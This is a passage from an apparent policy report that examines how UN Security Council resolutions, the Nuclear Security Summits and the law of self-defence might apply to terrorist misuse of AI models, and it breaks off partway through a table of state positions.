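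State practice has favoured those who defend the Council's power to legislate. States submitted their reports on Resolution 1373 and did not contest its legality in any organised way, and in 2014 the Council legislated again, obliging states to prosecute people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups. This acquiescence is weaker evidence than it looks, because few governments wanted to oppose the United States in 2001 and submitting a report takes little effort. Still, a government would now find it hard to argue that the Council has no power to pass a general law about AI, and would do better to argue that the particular law was a bad one.

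### From the Khan network to Resolution 1540

The Council passed its second law in response to a smuggling network, not an attack. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had helped Pakistan build its nuclear bomb, spent years selling designs and parts for uranium-enriching centrifuges to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A factory in Malaysia made components, and traders in Dubai moved them. In October 2003 Western governments had a German-owned ship diverted to Italy, where inspectors found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Khan confessed on television the following February, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. The nuclear treaties bound governments, not the businessmen who worked with Khan, and some of those businessmen had apparently broken no local law.

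President Bush had asked the UN for a resolution in September 2003, before the ship was stopped, but the scandal made the idea hard to oppose. The five permanent members negotiated among themselves until March 2004 and only then gave a draft to the ten elected members. About fifty governments spoke at an open debate on 22 April.

Many states were unhappy with the draft resolution. It required countries without nuclear weapons to pass laws and guard their borders, but contained very little about the arsenals of the five permanent members, which had written it. India, which has nuclear weapons but no permanent seat, would not accept outside rules on matters that belonged to its parliament. Pakistan, then an elected member, doubted that the Council should be legislating at all. Others feared that a Chapter VII resolution would become a pretext for using force against states that were slow to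 comply, a fear made plausible by the invasion of Iraq a year earlier.

The sponsors gave some ground. They added language on disarmament and a paragraph protecting the existing treaties, and Britain and the United States put on record that the text did not authorise force. China had a reference to intercepting shipments removed. On 28 April 2004 the Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously, seven months after Bush's speech. The resolution requires every state to do three things:

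1. Give no support to non-state actors who try to develop, acquire, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
2. Pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do any of this, or to help or finance it.
3. Control "related materials", which means accounting for them, securing them, guarding them and policing their export.

A committee of all fifteen Council members, supported by a small group of experts, oversees the resolution. It works by consensus, collects reports, and matches states that need help with states that offer it. It cannot inspect a laboratory or fine a government. If a state ignores its duties, the committee can only report this to the Council.

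The duties have no end date, but the committee's mandate expires in November 2032 under Resolution 2663, which renewed it in November 2022. No permanent member blocked the renewal, even though Russia had invaded Ukraine nine months earlier. This suggests that keeping such weapons from terrorists is one of the few goals the five permanent members still share. It may also suggest that the committee is weak enough for all of them to accept.

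### What states reported and what they did

Most states have taken formal steps to comply. Within about two years, every UN member had sent at least one report on Resolution 1373. The financing treaty has grown from four parties to about 190. On Resolution 1540, 129 states had reported by April 2006, and about 185 of 193 had done so by the committee's comprehensive review in 2022. In 2011 the committee counted roughly 140 states with laws against non-state actors' involvement with the weapons the resolution covers, up from 65 in 2006.

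These figures come largely from the matrices, tables that the committee's experts keep for each country. Each matrix has several hundred boxes, one for each combination of measure and weapon type, and the experts fill a box when they find a law or regulation that seems to fit. The committee warns that the matrices do not measure compliance. A box for export controls looks the same whether a country has three hundred trained customs officers or only an unused provision in its penal code. The count can also rise when an expert finds an old law, even if nothing has changed at the border.

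Malaysia, where Khan's associates had their factory, passed its first comprehensive law on exports of this kind in 2010, six years after the resolution required it to. The resolution had a real effect, since such a law might have stopped the centrifuge parts, but a six-year delay is very long given how fast AI models improve.

The matrices have always recorded fewer measures for biological materials than for nuclear ones, particularly for accounting and physical security. More than 180 states have agreements that let the IAEA check their nuclear declarations, but no treaty inspectors count pathogens, which occur in nature, multiply, and are stored in ordinary hospitals. The 2021 Global Health Security Index found that 94% of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research, meaning research that could also help someone make a weapon. Resolution 1540 is therefore weakest on biological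 weapons, the type that AI is most likely to help a small group acquire.

Nobody can tell how many attacks the two resolutions have prevented. No terrorist group has used a nuclear weapon, either before or after Resolution 1540 was adopted in 2004. Islamic State made and used mustard gas in Iraq and Syria about a decade after the resolution, in territory where no government could enforce any law. At most, the record shows that the Council can get most countries to pass laws within five to ten years, and that enforcement depends on what each country was already able and willing to do.

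### No agreed definition of terrorism

Resolution 1373 requires states to punish terrorism severely but does not define it. The Council adopted the resolution seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, which was too little time to agree on a definition. Governments have been negotiating a comprehensive treaty on terrorism since India proposed one in 1996, but they still disagree about whether it should cover armies or people fighting a foreign occupation. Resolution 1566, adopted in October 2004, describes terrorism as serious violence against people, intended to spread terror or coerce a government, but the Council has not required states to adopt that wording.

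Each government therefore uses its own definition of terrorism. In August 2026 the American deputy ambassador told the Council that her country's three priority threats were "narco-terrorists and transnational gangs", "legacy Islamist terrorists" and "violent left-wing extremists" (Bruce, 2026, *Remarks At a UN Security Council Briefing On Threats to International Peace*). Russia put the opposition leader Alexei Navalny on its list of terrorists and extremists in 2022. These governments can all truthfully report to the Council that they are fighting terrorism as they define it.

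Human Rights Watch's *In the Name of Security* (2012) counted more than 140 countries that passed or tightened counter-terrorism laws in the decade after September 2001, many with vague definitions of terrorism. The preamble to Ethiopia's 2009 law referred to agreements under the United Nations, and in 2012 a court used the law to sentence the journalist Eskinder Nega to eighteen years in prison. Resolution 1373 gave such governments little reason to hesitate, because it mentions human rights only once, in a passage about checking that asylum seekers are not terrorists.

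Its defenders have a fair answer to part of this, which is that Ethiopia and Egypt jailed critics long before 2001 and would have found another excuse. The Council has also tried to repair the omission by telling states, since 2003, that their measures must comply with human rights law. In 2006 the General Assembly, where every country has a vote, adopted a counter-terrorism strategy by consensus. One of its four parts concerns human rights and the rule of law, as the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *United Nations Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy* sets out. But these corrections came after many of the laws had passed, and governments have not had to repeal much. They can still excuse a harsh law by saying the Council demanded it, as they first could in 2001.

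Resolution 1540 largely avoids the problem. Its ban applies to any non-state actor, so a prosecutor does not have to prove a political motive. It covers a lone scientist with a grudge as well as al-Qaeda. A resolution on AI should likewise apply to any non-state actor, whatever the motive.

### The Council's statement of September 2026

Government counter-terrorism officials met at the UN in late June 2026 for a week of events marking twenty years of the General Assembly's strategy. IANS's *AI, digital platforms super-charging terrorist capabilities* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres told them AI, digital platforms and unmanned weapons had "supercharged" terrorists' ability to recruit, finance and plan attacks. The Assembly also completed its ninth review of the strategy, in talks led by Finland and Morocco. According to a United Nations transcript, one speaker in that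 debate warned that terrorist groups exploit heavy-handed responses, which alienate the communities whose trust governments need.

On 11 September 2026, the twenty-fifth anniversary of the 2001 attacks, the Council adopted a presidential statement, a non-binding text that all fifteen members agree to and the Council's president issues on their behalf. Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) lists the Council's concerns as rising deaths, a wider geographic spread, foreign fighters, the internet, and drones that attack infrastructure or carry drugs and arms. The Council asked states to cooperate against terrorists' use of new technologies and acknowledged that technology can also help governments stop terrorists.

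The talks beforehand were reportedly tense, according to UN News, and governments disagreed over which groups to name and over the language on new technology. Accounts differ on whether the Council mentioned AI. Xinhua's summary refers to "new technologies" without singling out AI. Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* quotes a unanimous "press statement", an even less formal kind of text, that called for an effective system to counter terrorists' use of AI, among other things. Even if that wording is right, the document has no legal force and creates no duty concerning AI.

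UN News also called the statement the Council's first on terrorism in five years, as did Mehta (2026), in *Together, We Hunted Down Bin Laden*. That seems to be wrong, because ThePrint's *Under India's presidency, UNSC adopts statement underscoring obligation of nations* covers one from December 2022, and the United Nations (2025) announced another in January 2025, which Algeria had proposed after a debate about Africa. The Council kept agreeing on statements about terrorism throughout the war in Ukraine, whereas a five-year gap would imply that it had been paralysed and then recovered. It has struggled to agree on anything more specific.

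The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the meeting that condemning terrorism "remains one of those few things we all do together" on a Council that often disagrees. Radio Pakistan's *Pakistan calls for renewed, comprehensive global action against terrorism* (2026) reports that Pakistan's ambassador paid tribute to the dead, seven of them Pakistani, and expressed solidarity with the United States. Within a week, India was using the Council to criticize Pakistan. The New Indian Express' *'Architects of 9/11 were not hiding in caves'* (2026) reports that India's envoy said the "architects" of September 11 had not been hiding in caves, a reference to bin Laden's house in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad.

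The great powers agree more than that quarrel suggests. In the Council's August briefing, both the United States and China named the Afghan branch of Islamic State as a persistent threat, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs urged the Taliban to act against every terrorist group on Afghan soil. But the United States also said, in a speech quoted by VOA, that it would not support UN bodies "misaligned with our priorities", and a new committee to oversee AI would have to meet that condition to get US support.

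### Whether the existing law reaches AI models

A lawyer in a foreign ministry would probably look at Resolution 1540 first, because reinterpreting a law is easier than amending one. Its ban on non-state actors making biological weapons applies whatever tools they use. In any country that had implemented the resolution, the attackers in the biological scenario would be criminally liable, as would anyone who knowingly helped them. A company whose model they had misused would probably not be criminally liable, since liability for helping someone commit a crime normally requires some knowledge of the crime.

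Resolution 1540 does not require any country to control AI models until a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list covers them. The duty to secure and guard items applies to "related materials", which the resolution defines as materials, equipment and technology that are covered in one of these ways and could be used to design, develop, produce or use these weapons. An AI model that can troubleshoot the synthesis of a virus could arguably be used in this way.

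In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added the weights of the most powerful closed models to its export control list but exempted open-weight models. In May, before companies had to comply, it said it would rescind the rule. Such controls are limited because they generally exclude information that is already public, which includes published models. The resolution's requirements to account for and guard items also fit badly, because no government can do either for the downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

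| | Engineered pathogen | Cyberattack on hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Is the attack a crime that Resolution 1540 tells states to punish? | Yes, with or without AI | No, the resolution covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons |
| Does Resolution 1373 apply to the attackers? | Yes if they are terrorists, doubtful for a lone killer without a cause | Yes if they are terrorists, doubtful for a gang that wanted a ransom |
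| Must states control the AI model? | Only if a treaty, an arrangement or a national list covers it | No |
| Must states help obtain the AI company's records? | Arguable | Arguable, and only if the attack counts as terrorism |

The right-hand column is more worrying. Criminals have already shut down hospitals for money, and if a gang did so on a scale that killed hundreds, neither resolution would clearly apply. A government could declare the gang terrorists, as the United States now does with drug cartels, but other governments would not have to agree.

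A new resolution could close these gaps, and the Council has most of the legal tools. It would have to find that the misuse of AI by non-state actors threatens international peace, which few states would dispute soon after an attack. It could then require states to criminalise that misuse, to make developers protect the weights of models above some level of danger, to make gene-synthesis firms screen their customers and orders, and to make AI companies preserve their records and hand them over to investigators. The last requirement has a precedent in Resolution 2396, which in 2017 obliged states to build systems for collecting passenger records from airlines. That resolution also set a precedent for surveillance, and the governments that misused Resolution 1373 would welcome a vaguely worded duty to monitor what people ask chatbots.

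Someone would have to decide which AI models are dangerous enough to be covered. The Council would need to hand this decision to an expert body, because its members took seven months over Resolution 1540, and a technical threshold written into a resolution could be out of date by the time they voted. Members would then argue about who sits on that body. Security Council Report (2026), from an independent group that follows the Council, calls the Council's engagement with new technology so far "limited, fragmented, and politically contested".

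The timing also depends on the kind of attack. In 2001 everyone could see what had happened. After the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic, the Council took sixteen weeks to adopt a resolution, mostly because the United States and China could not agree on whether to mention the organization. A dispute about the origin of an engineered epidemic could similarly delay the Council.

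The largest obstacle is that a serious rule on AI would fall most heavily on the United States and China, whose companies build the leading models and which both have a veto. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 required little of the permanent members, which already had most of the necessary laws, and a great deal of everyone else. The United States and China would readily vote to punish the attackers and to make poorer countries screen gene orders. A binding limit on publishing model weights is the clause most likely to be dropped from the draft. If no attack forces the question earlier, the next scheduled occasion to raise it is the comprehensive review of Resolution 1540 that Resolution 2663 requires after five years, around the end of 2027.

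## The Nuclear Security Summits and the voluntary coalitions

Governments that want rules on AI before then need not wait for the Council. Willing countries can act together, and no permanent member can veto what they do. After 2001 the United States and its partners formed several such groups to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Between 2010 and 2016 President Obama also brought together the leaders of about fifty countries at four summits on securing the materials for nuclear bombs. No terrorist had set off a nuclear bomb, so the results give some idea of how much governments will do to prevent a catastrophe they fear but have not suffered.

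### Three coalitions

The G8, made up of seven rich democracies and Russia, launched the Global Partnership in Canada in 2002. Its members pay for projects in other countries. They promised up to $20 billion over ten years, half of it from the United States, mainly to destroy or secure former Soviet weapons and materials. They later extended the partnership past 2012 and took on projects worldwide, and by 2018 it had more than 25 members. Russia, once a member and the main recipient, has been outside the partnership since 2014, when the other seven suspended it from the G8 for annexing Crimea. The partnership continues under the G7. Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, reports that its focus has shifted to chemical and biological threats. After an engineered epidemic, the partnership could fund laboratory security in poorer countries.

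President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003 with ten partner countries. Members promise to stop and search ships, aircraft and trucks suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction or parts for them. They also train together and share information. The initiative has no treaty, secretariat or budget, and a country joins by endorsing a statement of principles. It gives members no new legal powers, so the United States had to sign separate agreements with countries such as Panama and Liberia to speed up permission to board their ships. More than 100 countries had endorsed the principles by 2023. Russia joined in 2004, but China has stayed out because it doubts that such searches are legal. American officials credited the initiative with stopping a ship that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, though others involved said that operation was separate.

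Bush and Vladimir Putin announced the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism in July 2006. Thirteen countries, including China, attended its first meeting, and about 90 eventually joined, according to the profile *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit. Members mostly ran exercises for the officials who would respond to a theft or an attack. In 2015, for example, the Netherlands held a mock trial to practise using nuclear evidence in court, and in 2018 Mexico rehearsed managing a radioactive crime scene.

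The Global Initiative continued after Russia annexed Crimea. An American and a Russian official co-chaired its June 2016 meeting, the Arms Control Association reported, and Putin sent it a supportive message in 2019. In 2022, after the full invasion of Ukraine, its website announced a pause in all official meetings "until further notice". The United States and Romania then organised a replacement, the Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism. Participants from 63 countries attended its November 2024 meeting in Bucharest, according to Laili (2025), in *Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism (Global FTPRNT)*. Only 29 countries joined the two organisers in a joint statement, Bangladesh Pratidin (2024) reported. The keynote address dealt with nuclear security in wartime, particularly in Ukraine, which suggests that the organisers were not trying to win Russia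 back.

### How the summits worked

In Prague in April 2009, Obama called nuclear terrorism the most immediate and extreme threat to global security and asked for the world's vulnerable nuclear material to be secured within four years. Holgate explains the reasoning behind the plan in an essay in Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2018). A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and no terrorist group has the industry needed to make either. But a group that stole enough of either might be able to build a crude bomb, because much of the design information is public. The best defence is therefore to guard the material or get rid of it. Research reactors had spread highly enriched uranium to universities and laboratories over the decades, and at one point more than fifty countries had weapons-usable material.

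Holgate, who led the American preparations, writes in *The Nuclear Security Summits* that experts already knew how to secure nuclear material, but governments lacked the will to take hard and often expensive decisions. Her team decided that only presidents and prime ministers could supply that will. They invited about fifty countries from every continent, which together held more than 98% of the world's weapons-usable material. They kept the meetings outside the United Nations to avoid its negotiating habits. Forty-seven countries took part in Washington in 2010, 53 in Seoul in 2012, 53 in The Hague in 2014 and 52 in Washington in 2016.

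Each summit's communiqué was cautious because every participant had to accept it. The more useful promises took two other forms. A "house gift" was a pledge by one country to do something specific, such as ship its uranium abroad, ratify a treaty or open a training centre. A "gift basket", introduced in 2012, was a joint pledge by any group of countries. A country that disliked a gift basket could decline to sign it but could not stop others from signing. Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, found that gift baskets had from three to 35 signatories.

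None of these promises was legally binding. Governments rejected a common form for reporting on them, though more than 90% of participants submitted reports in their own formats in 2012 and again in 2014. Leaders were under pressure to keep their promises because they had made them in front of fifty other leaders, whom they would have to face again two years later. Holgate also admits that nuclear terrorism was not every leader's top concern and that Obama's "star power" drew some of them to the summits.

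In the most ambitious gift basket, from 2014, thirty-five countries promised to follow the IAEA's voluntary security guidelines in their own regulations and to let foreign experts review the results. The promise later became an IAEA document that any country could sign. Russia and Pakistan refused to sign it. China and India signed in 2016, though neither had previously been open to such initiatives, according to *A New Era for Nuclear Security* (Malin and Roth, 2016).

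### What the summits achieved

Cann and colleagues report that the number of countries with weapons-usable nuclear material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 by the end of 2015. It was 22 by 2018. South America, Southeast Asia, and Central and Eastern Europe no longer have any highly enriched uranium, according to Kutchesfahani and colleagues.

The Nuclear Security Summit website gives more than 3.2 tonnes of uranium and plutonium removed or otherwise disposed of, while Cann and colleagues give more than 1.5 tonnes, probably because they began counting later or left out some operations. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) puts the total at enough material for over 150 nuclear weapons, from more than fifty facilities in thirty countries. The same fact sheet estimates the world's stock at about 2,000 tonnes, so even 3.2 tonnes is only about one part in 600. But much of the removed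 material came from research sites, which would have been easier to steal from than a missile base.

Participants kept most of their promises. They made 60 national pledges in 2010 and fulfilled more than 90% within two years. The White House counted over 260 pledges from the first three summits and judged more than three-quarters complete by March 2016. Kutchesfahani and colleagues put the total at 935 commitments across all four summits, perhaps because they count each gift basket once for every country that signed it. A high completion rate is less impressive when countries choose their own targets. One of Britain's commitments was to ratify a treaty on nuclear terrorism, which it had done seven months before the first summit (Cann 2012, *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation*).

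The summits also helped bring a stalled treaty amendment into force. The original Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material mainly covered material in transit between countries. An amendment agreed in 2005 extended it to nuclear facilities and to civilian material in storage and use. The amendment needed 101 ratifications, which it reached just before the last summit, and it took effect on 8 May 2016. The amended convention still has no inspectors and does not cover military stocks.

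Those military stocks were the summits' largest omission. Pomper (2016) points out in *Nuclear Materials* that more than 80% of the world's weapons-usable material is non-civilian, and that the summits did not try to limit the plutonium that France and others separate from used reactor fuel. The summits also set no minimum security standard. Malin and Roth found that at least six countries still had no armed guards at their nuclear facilities in 2016, including the Netherlands, which had hosted the 2014 summit.

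An essay on New Paradigms Forum argued that Resolution 1540 had accomplished "vastly more" than the first summit's voluntary steps because it bound every state. That is legally true, but the resolution requires only "appropriate effective" protection and does not define the phrase. The summits, by contrast, persuaded individual governments to move specific stocks of uranium by a set date.

### How much would have happened anyway

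Ukraine is the strongest evidence that the summits mattered. According to Pomper, American officials had failed for nearly two decades to persuade Ukraine to give up 234 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several weapons. The United States then made Ukraine's attendance at the summits conditional on action, and the last of the uranium had left for Russia by the Seoul summit in March 2012. Ukraine had also changed presidents shortly before the first summit, which may have helped, but it is hard to believe the timing was a coincidence.

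Much of the other work began long before the summits. American programmes to secure Soviet material date from the early 1990s and expanded worldwide after September 2001. The White House's *Removal of HEU and plutonium from Germany* dates Germany's uranium returns to 1996. Argentina announced at the 2016 summit that it had eliminated its last highly enriched uranium, but only about 4 kilograms had remained after years of joint work that removed more than 40, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet on Joint Statement on High-Density Fuel Development*.

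Countries that did not take part in the summits offer a rough comparison. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list fourteen countries that eliminated their highly enriched uranium between December 2010 and August 2017. Five of them (Austria, Ghana, Jamaica, Serbia and Uzbekistan) never took part in a summit. Their figures also imply that 30 of the 35 participants that had not ratified the treaty amendment before April 2010 did so by mid-2018, against 52 of about 124 other countries, so participants ratified at roughly twice the rate of the rest. Some of that gap reflects who was invited, since countries with nuclear facilities have more reason to join a treaty about them.

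The summits probably did more to speed up and finish existing work than to start anything new. The slower pace afterwards fits this reading. Neakrase (2026), in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, counts fifteen countries that eliminated their civilian stocks, and only two that have eliminated their weapons-usable material since 2016. However, the countries easiest to persuade had already done so by then, so progress would have slowed even if the summits had continued.

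### Decline after 2014

The United States and Russia hold about 80% of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material, and their cooperation was the first to fail. They suspended a joint working group on nuclear energy and security in 2014, as relations broke down over Ukraine. The United States invited all 53 participants in the Hague summit to the 2016 summit, and only Russia declined. According to Holgate's 2018 essay, Russia also tried to undermine anything that looked like a legacy of the summits. Yet it kept chairing the Global Initiative for six more years, perhaps because it had helped found it and shared its leadership equally.

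The bodies meant to continue the summits' work did poorly even where Russia was not the main problem. A contact group of senior officials went dormant during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2024 the IAEA's conference on nuclear security failed for the first time to agree on a ministerial declaration. That year the agency carried out three expert reviews of countries' nuclear security, down from five or six a year before the pandemic. American funding for nuclear security abroad was already falling, and Holgate describes a "nosedive" in 2025.

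NTI publishes a Nuclear Security Index that scores countries out of 100, largely on their regulations, oversight and international commitments. The 2023 edition was the first to find that conditions were getting worse, according to NTI (2023). In the 2026 edition, scores fell for the two largest holders of nuclear material, the United States and Russia. NTI's *What the data shows* puts the United States at 66, down ten points, the largest drop any country has had between editions. It attributes the drop partly to three executive orders from 2025 that weakened the independence of the American nuclear regulator. Russia fell seven points to 47, while China rose one point to 65.

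NTI also estimates that Russia has produced enough new weapons-usable material since 2023 for more than 300 weapons, about twice what the White House said governments had removed or diluted during the summit years. The comparison is a little unfair to the summits, because material under Russian guard is harder to steal than uranium at a lightly protected university reactor. But it shows how little material the summits covered compared with the nuclear programmes outside their scope.

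Some countries' scores improved, with Britain gaining five points and Belarus seven. NTI names twelve countries that now lead on nuclear security, including Canada, Finland, Ghana, Japan, Jordan and Ukraine. NTI campaigns for stronger nuclear security, and its index is based on published rules, so it cannot show how well guards do their jobs. Even so, NTI's scores and the failed declaration in Vienna separately suggest that nuclear security efforts are weakening.

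### From uranium to AI models

Leaders who wanted to prevent a first or second AI-enabled attack might try to hold similar summits. Their success would depend on what they wanted to secure.

| | Bomb-grade material | AI models | Gene synthesis | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can governments count it? | Yes, by weight and site | No, once someone publishes the weights | Partly, from firms' records of orders | Mostly, because advanced chips come from very few factories |
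| Can a country give it up for good? | Yes | No, because copies remain elsewhere | No, firms must check every new order | In theory, but few would want to |
| Is there a safer substitute? | Low-enriched uranium for reactors | Models without dangerous biological skills | The same service with screening | No |

Computing power is the part of AI that most resembles uranium, because advanced chips are physical objects and large data centres are hard to hide. But Ukraine's uranium was of little use to its economy, whereas chips are useful for almost everything, and the United States and China are competing to have more of them. Restricting chips would also prevent less than restricting uranium does. A crude bomb needs about as much uranium today as it did in 1945, while the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year. Running a downloaded model takes far less computing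 power than training it.

The difference from nuclear material is greatest for AI models. When Mexico sent its highly enriched uranium abroad, thieves had one fewer country to steal from, regardless of what its neighbours did. House gifts work well when each pledge reduces the risk on its own, but control of AI models is mostly a weakest-link problem. A partial agreement would gain time only if it included every country whose companies are close to the frontier, which at present means at least the United States and China.

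The closest AI equivalent to the summits' shipments of uranium would be better protection of unreleased models' weights against theft by terrorists or criminals. The precedent is encouraging here because the models' owners also want to prevent theft. The switch from highly enriched to low-enriched reactor fuel has a rough parallel in models trained without dangerous biological knowledge, which would still be useful to nearly every customer. However, low-enriched fuel is hard to turn back into bomb material, while a determined user may be able to teach an open-weight model what its developer left out.

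Gene synthesis looks like the best subject for a gift basket. Many of the largest firms already screen orders voluntarily, a government can make screening compulsory by a fixed date, and no great power needs unscreened orders to compete with another. A summit could also draw in countries that would ignore a circular from an international agency. Attackers would look for a firm in a country that had not joined, but customs officers and firms in participating countries could refuse unscreened orders from elsewhere, which would give outsiders a commercial reason to join. The rules would also have to cover the machines that laboratories increasingly use to make DNA in-house.

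The summits show that governments can take real precautions without a disaster to force them. But these precautions required fairly little sacrifice. Governments mostly gave up material they no longer needed, and the nuclear powers kept their arsenals out of the negotiations. Asking the United States and China to limit their most capable AI models would be more like asking them to give up warheads than spare reactor fuel. A government asked to give up something of military value is also likely to remember that Russia seized Crimea two years after Ukraine gave up the last of its highly enriched uranium, even though keeping the uranium would probably not have prevented this.

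Companies would also have to take part, since they own most of the leading models and run most of the gene-synthesis services. The nuclear industry held its own summits alongside the leaders' meetings and made pledges, but Holgate wrote in 2025 that these "appear forgotten". After an attack, AI companies would probably offer pledges within days. Governments that wanted those pledges to last would need to turn them into regulations while leaders were still paying attention.

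## Military intervention after terrorist attacks

Regulations take months to write, and a government that has just lost hundreds of its citizens may want to use force much sooner. The United States went to war in Afghanistan 26 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and most other governments either helped or kept quiet. In March 2003 it invaded Iraq, partly to keep terrorists from getting weapons of mass destruction, and the invasion divided its allies.

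### Afghanistan, 2001

Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty treats an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each member then takes "such action as it deems necessary", which need not be military. Early on 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on the United States, NATO's secretary general, Lord Robertson, raised Article 5 with the US secretary of state, then defended the idea in a meeting that lasted five and a half hours (NATO, 2016). By that evening, the nineteen members had agreed that Article 5 would apply "if it is determined that this attack was directed from abroad" (NATO, 2001).

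The condition let members promise solidarity before they knew who they would be fighting. On 2 October an American official, Frank Taylor, briefed them on the investigation, and they concluded that al-Qaeda had carried out the attacks under the Taliban's protection, according to NATO (2001). Two days later they agreed to eight American requests, though the United States planned and ran the war itself. The requests included closer intelligence sharing, according to Robertson's *Statement to the Press* (2001), and the use of allies' airspace, ports and airfields, according to International Information Programs (2001), a US government publisher.

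On 20 September 2001 President Bush publicly demanded that the Taliban hand over al-Qaeda's leaders, close its camps and let Americans inspect them, and said the demands were not open to negotiation. The Taliban asked for evidence and still refused to surrender Osama bin Laden, as the Security Council had first ordered them to do in 1999. Bush could therefore point to two years of refusal. Few governments would have a similar record to cite in the weeks after an AI-enabled attack.

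American and British forces began bombing on 7 October. Negroponte (2001) wrote to the Council that the strikes on al-Qaeda's training camps and the Taliban's military installations were self-defence, a right the Council had recognised in Resolution 1368. He cited "clear and compelling information" that al-Qaeda, with Taliban support, had played a central role (quoted in International Information Programs, 2001). He also admitted that "there is still much we do not know" and added that self-defence might require action against "other States". Dawn reported that Secretary-General Kofi Annan told reporters the sentence about other States had caused anxiety among members.

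The Council's members "took note" of the American and British letters without authorising the military action or objecting to it, according to the United Nations' *Press Statement on Terrorist Threats by Security Council President* (2001). Canada, Australia, France and Germany sent forces, and Pakistan, until then the Taliban's main backer, opened its airspace. The United Arab Emirates was one of three governments that had recognised the Taliban. Its ministers supported efforts against terrorism but said only that they were "aware of the reasons" for the military operations, according to Al-Shamsi (2001), *Letter dated 11 October 2001 from the Permanent Representative*.

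Early support did not make the war a success. The Taliban lost Kabul in November 2001 and took it back in August 2021.

### Iraq, 2003

Bush argued that Saddam Hussein might give chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to terrorists, who could use them without leaving a trace. In November 2002 the Council unanimously ordered Iraq to admit inspectors and give a full account of its weapons. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons and described a "sinister nexus" between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The claim about the laboratories came largely from an Iraqi defector who later admitted lying.

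France, Russia and China wanted the inspections to continue, as did Germany, then an elected member. The United States, Britain and Spain drafted a second resolution to clear the way for war but withdrew it in March when they could not get nine votes and France had promised a veto. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from Turkish territory. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, relying on resolutions that dated back to the 1990 invasion of Kuwait.

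The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction after the 2003 invasion, found no stockpiles, only some munitions from before 1991. The US commission on the September 11 attacks found no working relationship between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

The United States had made a smaller mistake of the same kind in 1998. Thirteen days after al-Qaeda killed 224 people at the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, President Clinton ordered missile strikes on camps in Afghanistan and on a medicine factory in Sudan that officials linked to chemical weapons. The main evidence against the factory was a soil sample, and the United States never published proof of the link.

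A biology laboratory is at least as hard to judge from outside as a medicine factory, and an AI model is even harder to judge. A government that accused an enemy of supplying terrorists with a pathogen or a model would have to show its evidence to countries that remember Colin Powell's 2003 speech on Iraq's weapons. If it would not or could not do so, military action could split its allies as the Iraq war did, even if the accusation was true.

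### The unwilling or unable doctrine

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, held that an armed group's attack justifies force in self-defence against a state only if that state sent the group or was substantially involved. The American and British letters of 2001 stayed close to that rule by stressing the Taliban's support for al-Qaeda, as Brunnée and Toope (2017) point out in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*.

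The unwilling or unable doctrine removes the need to show that the host state was involved. Deeks (2012), in *Unwilling or Unable*, sets out the test in its basic form:

1. A group operating from another country carries out an armed attack.
2. The attacked state concludes that it must use force to stop a continuing threat.
3. It asks whether the host state is willing and able to suppress the group.
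4. If so, it must leave the job to the host. If not, it may use necessary and proportionate force on the host's territory without consent.

Deeks traced the idea to the law of neutrality, under which a country at war could act against enemy forces that a neutral state failed to expel. She thought the test was too vague to restrain anyone and proposed six factors to guide it. An attacked state should prefer consent or cooperation, weigh the nature of the threat, and ask the host to act and give it time to do so. It should also assess the host's control and capacity fairly, and consider both how the host proposes to deal with the threat and its past behavior. These factors can easily conflict, as they did in the May 2011 raid that killed bin Laden in Pakistan. American officials did not ask Pakistan to act first because they feared that a warning would compromise the mission.

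The United States invoked the "unwilling or unable" test in a letter to the Security Council in September 2014, when it began bombing Islamic State in Syria. Syria's government was also fighting Islamic State, but the United States did not ask for its consent. Corten (2016), in *The 'Unwilling or Unable' Test*, counted fifteen states in the coalition bombing Syria. Only four of them (the United States, Canada, Australia and Turkey) explicitly invoked the test at the UN. Canada's foreign minister had told parliament in October 2014 that there was no legal basis for action in Syria, but five months later Canada adopted the American argument. Germany and Belgium made a narrower claim, that Syria had lost control of the territory Islamic State held.

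Sources disagree on how many states accept the doctrine. A 2016 survey that Brunnée and Toope discuss found ten states explicitly in favour, three implicitly in favour, nine ambiguous and four opposed. They think it overstates support because it counts Germany and Belgium as supporters, and because Britain's letters to the Council never used the phrase. In February 2021 Mexico convened an informal Council meeting on the question, at which 33 other states spoke. The chair's summary in de la Fuente (2021), *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Permanent Representative of Mexico*, records "no common view". Just Security's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (2021) grouped the speakers by position, and the major powers' positions differed widely.

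| State | Position in February 2021 on striking a group inside another country |
|---|---|
| United States | Lawful without consent if the host is unwilling or unable to confront the group |
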